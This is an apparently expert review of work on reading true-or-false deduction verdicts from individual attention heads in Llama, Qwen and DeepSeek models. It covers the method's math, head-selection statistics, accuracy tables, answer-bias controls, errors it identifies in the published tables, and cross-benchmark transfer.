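$$S(\text{true}) - S(\text{false}) = (q_{\text{true}} - q_{\text{false}}) \cdot k_s$$

The verdict is "true" when this number is positive. In the example the difference between the queries is (0.5, −0.3). Its dot product with the first key is 0.72 and with the second −0.48, which match the gaps between the scores. Since the key is $W_K x_s$, where $x_s$ is the residual stream at the end of the statement, we can also write

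$$S(\text{true}) - S(\text{false}) = w \cdot x_s, \qquad w = W_K^\top (q_{\text{true}} - q_{\text{false}}).$$

For a given $w$, the verdict is a linear readout of the model's state at the end of the statement: a weighted sum of the entries of $x_s$, followed by a check of its sign. A linear probe does the same thing with trained weights, whereas here the model supplies them. (In practice models normalise the residual stream before it enters the head, so the readout is linear in the normalised state, and Qwen2.5 adds a constant to each key, which shifts the threshold.)

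$w$ varies from prompt to prompt, unlike the weights of a probe, because the representations of "true" and "false" already contain information from the premises and the statement by the time they reach the head's layer. Subtracting one query from the other removes anything added equally to both, but any difference in how the context affects the two words remains in $w$.

If $w$ is nearly the same for every prompt, everything specific to the question comes from $x_s$. Lower layers must then have worked out the verdict by the end of the statement, and the head only makes it visible. If $w$ varies a lot, the verdict may be in neither $w$ nor $x_s$. For example, the key might encode only whether the statement contains a "not", as +1 or −1, and the difference between the queries might encode only whether the rule about the property contains one. Their product would be positive exactly when both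 contain a "not" or neither does. On chains without distractors, this polarity shortcut gives the right answer at any depth, so a single dot product could produce the verdict without the model having followed any hops.

One test that would help tell these cases apart is to average $q_{\text{true}} - q_{\text{false}}$ over the calibration questions and use that fixed vector for every test question. If accuracy stayed about the same, the verdict would be present at the end of the statement, though it could still rest on a shortcut computed there. If accuracy fell sharply, the answer words would be contributing something specific to each question. Tulchinskii and colleagues do not report this test, which needs only vectors that the method already computes.

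*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a query-key dot product, as a single number, hides how the two tokens interact. Its method collects query-key pairs in which a chosen feature matches and pairs in which it doesn't, while holding other features constant. It then averages the products of query and key entries in each set and takes the difference, which shows which directions in the queries and keys carry the feature. In small attention heads trained on a retrieval task with two known features, swapping the keys' coordinates along these directions moved all the attention from one token to another, while swapping them along random directions had much less effect. Lee and colleagues also found interpretable directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models in the deduction study. The same method could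 be used to separate "rule and statement have the same polarity" from "the statement follows", although they caution that the features a researcher defines need not be the units the model uses.

### Select-and-copy heads in multiple-choice questions

The score originated in work on multiple-choice questions. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, first released in 2024 and since revised, Tulchinskii and colleagues looked for "select-and-copy" heads, which pick out the right option and carry its content forward. The query comes from the last token of the prompt and is compared with several keys, one from the line break after each option. The deduction study instead compares two queries with one key. In the multiple-choice version, the highest-scoring option is, apart from the effect of rotation, the one the head attends to most as the model is about to answer. The true-or-false version has only one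 position to attend to, so the head can't select among options.

They took 10,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), CosmosQA (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a scene) and HaluDialogue (choosing a reply in a conversation). To each question they added the options "I don't know" and "None of the above", which were never correct. They chose the best head on 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, with no worked examples in the prompt, were:

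| Benchmark | Model's own answer | Own answer, corrected by PriDe | Head score with rotation | QK-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0% | 62.4% | 62.7% | 63.4% |
| CosmosQA | 80.6% | 84.7% | 84.2% | 84.0% |
| HellaSwag | 38.8% | 63.0% | 59.5% | 63.4% |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2% | 58.3% | 56.6% | 57.0% |

The gain on HellaSwag is large, but PriDe almost matches it by estimating how much the model favours each answer letter and removing that preference from its output probabilities. So for this model, most of what the head recovered was also in the output, hidden by a bias towards certain letters. PriDe failed on the older Llama-2-7B, where it lowered MMLU accuracy from 26.7% to 15.5% while the QK-score reached 33.6%. Tulchinskii and colleagues attribute such failures to the two extra options. Leaving out RoPE changed the results in the table by less than one point on three of the four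 benchmarks.

Across 24 models, the largest gains over the model's own answer were 27.4 percentage points on HellaSwag and 49.8 on HaluDialogue. Some models lost accuracy. On MMLU, Llama-30B fell from 50.4% to 45.2% and Llama-2-70B from 59.7% to 56.7%. The gains tended to shrink when the model had learned the answer format. With five worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.6% on HellaSwag by itself and 64.9% through its best head. After fine-tuning on CosmosQA, Llama-2-7B was slightly more accurate by itself (86.3%) than through the head (84.0%).

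Other researchers have found related effects. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identified four heads in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images and text. These heads were among the ten most sharply focused on a single option label, whichever label set the questions used. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* analysed the residual stream instead of attention scores and also found that models often encode the correct option without choosing it.

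Tulchinskii and colleagues conclude that a model's errors mostly reflect a failure to settle on an option, rather than a correct choice in the middle layers that later layers overwrite. They counted how many of the 28 heads in each layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B favoured each option. In the first layer, all 28 favoured option A. Shortly before the middle, up to 25 favoured "I don't know", even on questions that the model went on to answer correctly. About four-fifths of the way up, as many as 22 heads favoured the correct option when the model's answer was right. When it was wrong, no option gained more than about half the heads in the last third of the network. If 22 heads in one layer favour the correct option, the information is available from many heads in that layer, not only the best one.

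They also devised a way to rank heads without labelled questions. It multiplies two quantities:

$$\text{HeadScore} = (\text{average attention to the options}) \times (\text{share of questions on which the head departs from its usual option})$$

Attention to the options is the total weight the last token gives to the line breaks after them. A head that puts 60% of its attention there and picks an option other than its most frequent one on 70% of questions scores 0.42, while a head that always attends to option D scores zero. In Llama-2-7B, the four most reliable heads all ranked in the top 20 by this measure on the real benchmarks. The measure rewards variety, though, so a head that always chose the longest option could score well. It also has no direct counterpart for true-or-false questions, which have only one position to attend to, so the deduction study needs labelled questions to find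 its heads.

Tulchinskii and colleagues tested whether the models depend on select-and-copy heads by setting the outputs of the top ten to zero in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Accuracy fell sharply on most benchmarks, sometimes below chance. For comparison, they removed ten random heads from the middle layers, where the top heads also lie. The revised abstract reports, without qualification, that accuracy collapses to near-random levels. But an appendix reports that in two fine-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, removing the selected heads sometimes did no more damage than removing the same number of random ones.

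### Choosing one head among a thousand

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all, and the deduction study chooses among them with 600 calibration questions. Suppose every head guesses. The number of correct answers per head then has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{600 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 12.2$, which is 2.04 percentage points. The highest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the luckiest head would score about

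$$50\% + 3.25 \times 2.04\% \approx 56.6\%.$$

Adding heads raises this figure slowly. With the 5,120 heads of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it would be about 57.5%. The number of questions matters much more. With only 50, the luckiest of 1,024 guessers would get about 73%, enough to outrank a head with a modest but real signal. Tulchinskii and colleagues recommend at least about 400 questions, which would lower the figure to about 58%.

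The calculation assumes that the heads' verdicts are independent of one another, and that each head's verdicts on different questions are independent. Neither assumption holds exactly. Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, so their errors tend to coincide. This makes the effective number of independent heads smaller than 1,024, which lowers the expected maximum.

The questions are also related, because each one has a negated counterpart. A head whose verdict stays the same under negation gets exactly one question right in each pair, so it always scores 50%. When the verdict always flips, the head gets both right or both wrong. If all 600 calibration questions came in such pairs, that head's score would depend on only 300 independent guesses, and the best of 1,024 such heads would score about 59% by chance.

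Testing the chosen head on separate questions removes the inflation. A head that scored highest by luck has no advantage on new questions, and its score on 6,000 of them would normally be within about 1.3 points of 50%. Each modus ponens test in the deduction study has more than 6,000 questions, and most of the best heads score far above that range. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how models integrate evidence, also selects and evaluates heads on separate blocks of conversation.

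The two sets of questions in the deduction study may not be fully separate. Tulchinskii and colleagues ensured that no combination of premises and statement appears in both, but a question could still be in one set and its negated counterpart in the other. A head that reverses its verdict with the negation would then keep some of its chance advantage on the test. Even if all 600 counterparts were among the roughly 6,100 test questions, they would make up only a tenth of the test, so an advantage of 6.6 points on them would add about 0.7 points to the total. A regularity in the wording is a more serious concern, because the same program generates both sets, and a head that exploits the regularity will do equally well on both.

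## How accurate the best heads are as depth and distractors grow

Tulchinskii and colleagues ran this procedure on 13 models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 families. They compared each model's best head with the model's own answer, the output baseline. The prompts contained no worked examples.

The questions came in 15 conditions. Five used only modus ponens, at depths of one to five hops, and five used proofs of the same depths that combine several deduction rules. The last five used one hop of modus ponens with one to five distractors. For each condition, the researchers set aside 600 questions for calibration, half with the answer "true" and half "false", and tested on the rest. That left 6,144 to 6,364 test questions per condition for modus ponens, 6,268 with distractors and 2,752 to 2,956 for the mixed rules. For a head that is right 85% of the time, sampling error is about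 one percentage point either way for modus ponens and one and a half for mixed rules. It could be somewhat larger because the questions come in negated pairs.

Each cell in the table gives the best head's accuracy, then the output's, in percent. The table omits the two models with 1.5 billion parameters, whose published figures contain apparent copying errors.

| Model | Modus ponens, 1 hop | Modus ponens, 5 hops | Mixed rules, 1 hop | Mixed rules, 5 hops | 1 hop, 1 distractor | 1 hop, 5 distractors |
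|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 88.9 / 67.7 | 84.4 / 60.7 | 74.7 / 56.8 | 70.0 / 53.5 | 87.3 / 65.8 | 85.0 / 62.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 97.8 / 89.4 | 91.1 / 74.1 | 75.8 / 65.6 | 69.6 / 47.9 | 96.3 / 79.6 | 85.5 / 66.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.9 / 86.3 | 82.2 / 61.0 | 72.2 / 60.2 | 67.7 / 50.6 | 86.7 / 74.0 | 75.5 / 61.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 98.3 / 98.4 | 93.2 / 83.2 | 82.0 / 83.8 | 68.7 / 59.5 | 96.1 / 94.7 | 92.2 / 83.6 |
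| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1 / 59.4 | 68.5 / 72.1 | 65.5 / 59.8 | 69.9 / 57.7 | 77.3 / 67.1 | 68.5 / 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98.8 / 98.4 | 86.8 / 87.8 | 80.8 / 68.5 | 70.5 / 57.3 | 95.3 / 96.3 | 77.0 / 66.7 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 100.0 / 99.9 | 99.6 / 97.4 | 98.9 / 98.1 | 83.5 / 79.5 | 99.7 / 99.6 | 98.5 / 89.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 99.9 / 100.0 | 99.4 / 97.6 | 98.9 / 99.2 | 86.3 / 82.5 | 99.7 / 99.3 | 96.1 / 89.2 |
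| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 99.9 / 96.6 | 96.8 / 90.6 | 97.2 / 90.5 | 84.0 / 74.5 | 99.6 / 96.9 | 93.2 / 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 100.0 / 99.9 | 99.2 / 85.0 | 95.4 / 92.7 | 81.0 / 77.1 | 100.0 / 99.9 | 94.3 / 75.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98.2 / 98.7 | 84.2 / 63.0 | 82.3 / 65.1 | 70.7 / 54.1 | 94.5 / 96.0 | 85.4 / 78.4 |

### Heads decline too, but usually more slowly

Across all 15 conditions, these eleven models allow 165 comparisons between head and output. The head was more accurate in 143 of them and the output in 21, with one tie. (Tulchinskii and colleagues publish the accuracies but not this tally.)

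The best head's advantage over the model's output tends to appear as the questions get harder. With one distractor, the best head of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was 99.97% accurate and the model's output was 99.9% accurate. With five, the head got 94.3% right and the output got 75.2%. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the output was slightly more accurate than the best head on one-hop modus ponens, but 21 points less accurate at five hops.

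In all eleven models, however, the best head was less accurate at five hops of modus ponens than at one. The loss ranged from 0.4 points in Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 20.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. In nine of the eleven, the model's output lost more accuracy than the head did.

A simple model of the errors helps to compare the two kinds of decline. Suppose a verdict survives each hop with probability $p$ and turns into a coin toss as soon as one hop fails. Accuracy at depth $d$ is then

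$$A(d) = p^d + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - p^d\right) = \frac{1 + p^d}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \left(2A(d) - 1\right)^{1/d}.$$

For the DeepSeek model's best heads, the one-hop accuracy gives $p = 0.963$ and the five-hop accuracy gives 0.927, so their accuracy declines roughly as it would with a steady loss of 4% to 7% per hop. For the output, $p$ falls from 0.975 to 0.763. Most of that fall comes from a sudden drop between three hops (86.4% correct) and four (68.8%), whereas evenly accumulating errors would produce a gradual decline. Either the model's computation breaks down at four hops or something other than deduction begins to affect its answers.

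The best heads are less accurate with mixed rules than with modus ponens in almost every condition, and in the largest models their accuracy also falls much more with depth. Over five hops, the best head of Llama-3-70B-Instruct lost 0.4 points with modus ponens and 15.4 with mixed rules, while that of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lost 0.8 and 14.4. Several smaller models lost less with mixed rules than with modus ponens, but only because they started so low. Llama-3-8B, for example, went from 72.2% to 67.7% with mixed rules. At five hops of mixed rules, no model's best head exceeded 86.3% accuracy, and the models' outputs were 4 to 22 points less accurate than their best heads.

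### Where the model's own answer is better

Tulchinskii and colleagues write that the best head "consistently outperforms" the baseline, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a clear exception. On modus ponens its output was more accurate at every depth from two to five:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, modus ponens | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best head | 98.8% | 95.8% | 91.9% | 88.0% | 86.8% |
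| Output | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% | 87.8% |

The differences at two, three and four hops are too large to be sampling error, but the difference at five hops may not be. The same model's output was also more accurate than its head with one or two distractors, and less accurate with three or more. With mixed rules, the head was more accurate at every depth, by 10 to 14 points. Even within one model, then, whether the head or the output is more accurate depends on the condition.

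The untuned Llama-3.1-8B's output beat its best head at four and five hops and with three to five distractors. In most of the other cases where the output beat the head, the gap was less than one point and both scores were close to 100%. But the DeepSeek model's output beat the head by 4.3 points with two distractors (94.0% against 89.7%).

Instruction tuning, which might teach a model to state its verdict, did not consistently narrow the gap between the best head and the output in the two pairs of 8-billion-parameter models. At five hops of modus ponens, tuning Llama-3-8B raised the output's accuracy by 22 points and the best head's by 11. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output gained 16 points and the best head 18.

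### Depth and distractors apart

The experiment covers 15 of the 60 possible combinations of two rule sets, five depths and zero to five distractors. None of the 15 has both distractors and more than one hop, so the results don't show how well any head does on a five-hop chain surrounded by irrelevant rules, where an internal check on reasoning would be most useful.

The two series can still be compared. One hop with five distractors is logically simpler than five hops without distractors, because it takes only one rule once the right one has been found. Yet in eight of the eleven models, the best head did worse on the one-hop task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it scored 77.0% on one hop with distractors and 86.8% on five hops without them. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the scores were 94.3% and 99.2%. Two models showed the opposite order, and Llama-3.1-8B had the same score on both.

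One explanation is that picking out the relevant premise is harder for these models than chaining premises together. Another is that some heads rely on the polarity shortcut, comparing only the last rule with the statement, which can fail once there are distractors. The shortcut can't fully explain the results, because most of these heads get worse with depth, and a head that applied it perfectly would not. The near-perfect scores of the 70-billion-parameter models at five hops fit either explanation. Testing five hops with one distractor about the same property would help distinguish the two, and the researchers had already modified the generator to vary the number of distractors.

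### A new head for each condition

Tulchinskii and colleagues chose the best head separately for each condition, using calibration questions with the same depth and number of distractors. A row of best-head scores may therefore combine several different heads, so it may not show how well a single "checkpoint" works across conditions.

Choosing the best head anew at each depth can make the decline look gentler than it is for the head that does best on easy questions. Suppose head A scores 95%, 90% and 75% at depths of one, three and five, and head B scores 85%, 84% and 83%. The best-head figures are then 95%, 90% and 83%, a drop of 12 points, while head A drops 20. Head B is stable, but at depth one it scores 10 points below the best-head figure.

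A head used as a monitor must be chosen before anyone knows how many hops the next question needs. Tulchinskii and colleagues plot the accuracy of five individual heads for each of several models and describe these heads as stable regardless of the number of steps. But they give no table of in-domain figures for them, and they picked the five from the top performers across the conditions, so the choice relied on calibration results from the harder questions. A stricter experiment would choose a head using only one-hop questions, then test the same head on questions with two to five hops.

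Their earlier work on multiple-choice questions gives an idea of how much accuracy can be lost by fixing a head. Tulchinskii and colleagues chose heads using plain prompts and reused them after adding explicit instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B, this did not reduce accuracy on two of the four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, the fixed head scored 58.4%, compared with 67.9% for heads chosen for each prompt and 51.7% for the model's own answers. On HaluDialogue, the fixed head scored 54.9%, losing the small advantage that heads had over the model's own answers (55.3%). The instruction-tuned version of the same model lost no accuracy on any benchmark. Adding an instruction is also a milder change than adding four hops.

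Some heads seem to keep their role under larger changes. In the deduction study, many of the best heads in the untuned Llama-3-8B were also among the best in the instruction-tuned version, though others worked in only one of the two. The strong heads also appeared in similar places, after the first third of the layers and, in the Qwen models, mostly in the last half or third.

### Whether the output baseline is fair

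The head had the benefit of 600 labelled questions in each condition, or 9,000 per model over the whole experiment, while the output had none. According to *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), methods that detect a model's false statements from its hidden states typically require either labelled examples like these or a special way of generating text.

Choosing one head from 1,024 takes only ten bits of information from the labels, far less than a classifier with thousands of trained weights can learn from them. But that is enough to correct a bias towards one of the two answers.

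The model's margin on a question is the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". Suppose the margins are 3.1 and 2.4 for two entailed statements and 0.9 and 0.3 for two refuted ones. All four are positive, so the model answers "true" every time and gets 50%. Yet both entailed statements have higher margins than both refuted ones, so a threshold of 1.5 instead of zero would give 100%. If a head's scores were shifted in the same way, it too would get 50% on the calibration questions, and nobody would select it. Head selection thus favours heads whose scores happen to be centred on zero, while the model's output margins go through no such selection and may be centred elsewhere.

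A bias of this kind could account for large gaps. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gets 75.2% right with five distractors. Its mistakes may be spread evenly over both answers, or it may get nearly all questions with one of the answers right and only half of the rest, in which case a better threshold might recover much of the loss. The published tables do not separate questions by their correct answer, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

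One result suggests that not all of the outputs' errors are errors of deduction. On modus ponens, the accuracy of the untuned Llama-3.1-8B's output rose with depth, from 59.4% at one hop to 72.1% at five. Adding five distractors also raised its accuracy on one-hop questions, to 70.0%. Harder deductions can't make a model better at deducing, so something else must have lowered its accuracy on the short, easy prompts.

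Answer bias is common among models of this size when they have to answer at once. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about inferences with words such as "probably" and "must", with written reasoning turned off wherever possible. For each model, they computed accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer was "yes" and on those whose correct answer was "no", and took the lower figure as a floor. A model that always gives the same answer would have a floor of zero, and one that guesses at random would have a floor of 50%. Only nine of the 29 models exceeded 50%.

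Two models from the deduction study seem to be among the 29. DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters gave neither answer to 61.5% of the questions. It was right on 39% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 0.1% of those whose answer was "no". Llama-3.1-8B had almost no bias but was close to chance on both kinds of question. Correcting the threshold could do little for such a model, but it might greatly help one that almost always prefers one answer. At five hops of modus ponens in the deduction study, the head was 21 points more accurate than the output in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, while in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the output was one point more accurate than the head. Answer bias would produce this pattern, but the two tasks differ too much for this to be more than a hint.

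In *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) found the opposite bias in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and other models, which answered "no" too readily on mathematical and logical questions. They traced this partly to attention heads that focus on the word "No" in the instruction, whatever the question. For each model, they listed the 100 heads that did this most on each of three kinds of task, and the lists overlapped by 74% to 80%. The instructions in the deduction study's prompts also name both answers, so such heads could influence the output there.

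### Two controls that would settle it

One remedy is to move the output's threshold. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) answered "yes" only when

$$\ell_{\text{yes}} > \ell_{\text{no}} + \gamma,$$

where $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$ are the model's scores for the two answers. They chose $\gamma$ so that half of the predictions were "yes". This requires no labels if the correct answers are known to be balanced, as they are in the deduction study. Alternatively, researchers could avoid thresholds altogether and report how often a randomly chosen entailed statement gets a higher margin than a randomly chosen refuted one, for the output and for the head.

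The other control is a linear probe trained on the same 600 labels. It could read the residual stream at the end of the statement, where the head's key comes from. That vector has 4,096 entries in Llama-3-8B, so the probe would need a penalty on large weights. Otherwise it could fit the 600 labels perfectly without learning anything general. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes probes of this type that read the final truth value in PrOntoQA from each layer at the end of each written reasoning step.

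If the output with a corrected threshold matched the head's accuracy, the verdict would already be in the model's own probabilities, and the head would add nothing. If only the probe matched the head, the model would still contain a more accurate verdict than it outputs, but the head would be just one way of reading it.

Burns and colleagues applied both remedies to five models and ten datasets. On average, the raw output was right 62.8% of the time, the output with a balanced threshold 67.2%, and a probe with labels, usually 600 per dataset, 83.7%. Correcting the threshold thus closed only about a fifth of the gap between the raw output and the probe. But in the multiple-choice study, correcting for favoured answer letters made the output of Llama-3.1-8B almost as accurate as its best head on HellaSwag. We can't infer from either result how much of the gap a correction would close on the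 deduction questions.

A more demanding test compares the probe with a model that has also been trained on labels. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, found that probes beat the outputs of two older models on three sets of factual questions. They noted that this might not be surprising, since the probes had many training examples and the outputs had none. After they fine-tuned one of the models, GPT2-XL, on correct question-and-answer pairs, its output beat the original model's probe on two of the three sets, by 6.9 and 4.0 points, and trailed it by 1.7 points on the third.

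Liu and colleagues also found that the probe and the output often failed on different questions, and a weighted average of the two beat the probe alone in four of six cases. Tulchinskii and colleagues report only total accuracies, so it is unclear whether the best head only corrects the output's mistakes or also misses some questions the output gets right.

### Errors in the published tables

The figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with one to five distractors are identical, digit for digit, to its figures for one to five hops of modus ponens. The match covers all ten numbers, five for the head and five for the output:

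| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best head, by hops and by distractors | 96.27% | 91.49% | 89.95% | 84.87% | 83.79% |
| Output, by hops and by distractors | 94.10% | 81.97% | 76.94% | 72.73% | 69.46% |

The two series come from different questions, so one is almost certainly a copy of the other. Nothing in the tables identifies the original.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has a similar problem. Its best-head scores at three, four and five hops of modus ponens are identical to Qwen's (89.95%, 84.87% and 83.79%), though the outputs differ. Its score at two hops is 80.39%, so the head would have to improve by almost ten points from two hops to three. Its one-hop score, 91.49%, also matches Qwen's two-hop score. Without these figures, nothing supports the head's apparent 34-point advantage over the model's output at five hops. That output stayed between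 48.7% and 53.6% in all 15 conditions, which is about what a constant answer would score.

A smaller inconsistency concerns the size of the test sets. Three accuracies at two hops of modus ponens are 99.99%, but one mistake in the stated 6,204 questions would lower the score to 99.98%. A single run needs at least 6,667 questions to score 99.99%. The test sets may have included the 600 calibration questions, for a total of 6,804, or the scores may be averages over several runs. Including the calibration questions would change the best heads' scores by well under a point.

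The abstract is also inconsistent with the tables. Tulchinskii and colleagues state in the abstract and introduction that the heads remain robust up to a depth of six. But they generated PrOntoQA-OOD questions with at most five hops, and their results on the other two benchmarks stop at five and four. The abstract also puts the heads' advantage at up to 14%, while the tables contain much larger gaps, such as almost 30 points for Llama-3.1-8B at one hop of modus ponens. Neither number appears in the abstract of the February 2025 preprint, so both came in with a later revision. The ACL Anthology, which hosts the final version, lists no erratum for the paper.

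## Whether the heads track validity or something that goes with it

The best heads' accuracy on PrOntoQA-OOD could come from tracking whether a statement follows from its premises, or from a regularity that accompanies the correct answer in those questions, such as a match between a "not" in the statement and a "not" in the last rule. Testing the same heads on other benchmarks helps distinguish the two. A head that tracks validity should keep working when the wording changes, while one that relies on a regularity should fail where the regularity is missing and give wrong answers where it is reversed.

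### Ten heads on two new benchmarks

Tulchinskii and colleagues ran this test on two models. From each, they took five heads that ranked in the top ten under various PrOntoQA-OOD conditions and applied them to PARARULE Plus and Extended Multi-LogiEval. They label heads by layer and number, so (22, 26) is head 26 in layer 22. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the four depths of each benchmark.

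| Model and head | PARARULE Plus | Extended Multi-LogiEval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, (22, 26) | 55–74% | 51–54% |
| (22, 24) | 61–66% | 55–66% |
| (25, 22) | 54–62% | 48–52% |
| (21, 12) | 45–52% | 57–77% |
| (22, 16) | 24–34% | 47–53% |
| Model's output | 45–52% | 48–52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, (22, 9) | 71–80% | 24–45% |
| (26, 7) | 60–71% | 44–52% |
| (23, 5) | 60–67% | 38–56% |
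| (20, 6) | 53–61% | 55–61% |
| (17, 10) | 45–56% | 49–54% |
| Model's output | 62–65% | 48–51% |

Tulchinskii and colleagues present (22, 26) as a head that generalises across datasets. It beats the model's output at every depth of both benchmarks, but its lead is less than four points on Extended Multi-LogiEval, where it answers about 52.3% of the 3,600 questions correctly. Sampling error alone would rarely produce that accuracy, but it is far too low for the head's verdicts to be usable. Head (22, 24) is a better example because it scores about 55% or more at all eight depths.

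The models' output is also a weak baseline. On Extended Multi-LogiEval, the two models' answers are almost equally accurate at three of the four depths (48.34% and 48.35%, 50.11% and 50.10%, and 50.57% for both). Two different models are unlikely to match this closely by reasoning. They would match if both gave one particular answer to nearly every question, because their accuracy would then be about the share of questions for which that answer is correct.

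On PARARULE Plus, checking whether the statement contains "not" might give higher accuracy than any head in the table. In 27 rows of *PARARULE Plus Depth 3*, the depth-three part of the dataset on Hugging Face, all 14 statements without "not" are labelled true and all 13 statements with "not" are labelled false. Tulchinskii and colleagues balanced their PrOntoQA-OOD questions to remove this cue but used the PARARULE Plus test set unmodified. If the test set follows the same pattern, answering "false" whenever the statement contains "not" and "true" otherwise would get every question right.

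The rules in these rows always conclude that something has a property, never that it lacks one, so the polarity shortcut, which compares the last rule with the statement, also gives the right answer. A head that used this shortcut on PrOntoQA-OOD would transfer to PARARULE Plus just as well as a head that tracked validity, so successful transfer does not favour either explanation.

### A reversed head still carries information

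Head (22, 16) was among the best on PrOntoQA-OOD, but its accuracy on PARARULE Plus is only 24% to 34%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing its answers raises its accuracy to 66–76%, which is higher than that of (22, 26) at three of the four depths. A head with 24% accuracy separates true from false statements as well as one with 76% accuracy, because the two differ only in the sign of $w$ in the linear readout $w \cdot x_s$.

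To use a head's verdict, we have to know its sign in advance, and the score doesn't show when the sign has changed. Head (22, 9) of the Qwen model is the best head on PARARULE Plus, but its sign is reversed on the one-step questions in Extended Multi-LogiEval, where it gets only 24% right. About 25 labelled questions would nearly always be enough to determine the sign of a head this strongly reversed, so the problem is easy to fix in practice.

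If a head's score measured entailment, changing the benchmark should not reverse it, so a reversal counts against that interpretation. We would expect a reversal if the head instead responded to something that goes with true statements in one benchmark and false statements in the other.

Probes for factual truth can also reverse in this way. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements of fact about six topics and tested them on the same facts with "not" added. A probe passed if it ranked true statements above false ones more than half the time. The probes passed on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Small models may lack a truth signal that keeps its direction under negation, while the largest model tested seems to have one. The cross-benchmark tests of attention heads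 covered only models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

### Answer words, negation and rules

Extended Multi-LogiEval consists of questions with "yes" or "no" answers, so the score uses different queries and therefore a different $w$. This may be why (22, 26) fails there. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats answering a multiple-choice question as two steps, working out which option is correct and then connecting that option to the symbol the model will print. A head that scored well because of its role in the second step could easily depend on the answer words.

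But the switch to "yes" and "no" as answer words can't explain the reversal of head (22, 16), because PARARULE Plus uses "true" and "false". The switch doesn't always lower accuracy, either. Head (21, 12) is no better than guessing on PARARULE Plus but gets 77% of the one-step "yes"-or-"no" questions right. Rewording the Multi-LogiEval questions as statements to be judged "true" or "false" would measure the effect of the answer words directly.

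Negated wording might seem a more likely cause of the reversal. PrOntoQA-OOD has equal numbers of plain and negated statements, and half of each kind are true. In PARARULE Plus, if the displayed rows are typical, all the plain statements are true and all the negated ones are false. If a head is biased towards "true" whenever a statement contains "not", it would do worse on these two kinds of statement than on false plain statements and true negated ones.

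There is a limit to how much worse. Let $A$ be the head's accuracy on PrOntoQA-OOD and $B$ its accuracy on the two kinds of statement that PARARULE Plus also contains. $A$ is the average of $B$ and the accuracy on the remaining two kinds, which cannot exceed 100%, so

$$B \ge 2A - 1.$$

A head with $A = 80\%$ must have $B$ of at least 60%. $B$ can be as low as 24% only if $A$ is at most 62%, and the best heads in this model scored at least 71% in every condition. The published tables do not give $A$ for (22, 16). Unless that head was much weaker than the best ones, its response to the same kind of statement must have changed between the benchmarks. One possible reason is that many PARARULE Plus rules have "not" in their conditions, which could cause errors in a head that detects a matching "not" anywhere in the premises.

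The benchmarks also differ in their rules. Extended Multi-LogiEval starts from 13 rules of inference and PrOntoQA-OOD from six, and only modus ponens is on both lists. A head that handled the six rules correctly might fail on modus tollens ("every A is a B, and $a$ is not a B, so $a$ is not an A"). Accuracy by rule would show whether this happens, but Tulchinskii and colleagues report accuracy only by depth.

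PARARULE Plus also relies on the closed-world convention that anything that can't be derived is false. *Multi-Step Deductive Reasoning Over Natural Language* (2022), which introduced the benchmark, calls this negation as failure. According to *PrologMCP* (2026), PARARULE Plus applies it in a non-standard way, so that a condition such as "not quiet" holds whenever "quiet" is missing from the initial facts, even if the rules would later derive it.

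One question in the depth-three set gives these rules, among others:

1. If something is not quiet, then it is big.
2. If something is big and not quiet, then it is horrible.
3. All horrible animals are fierce.

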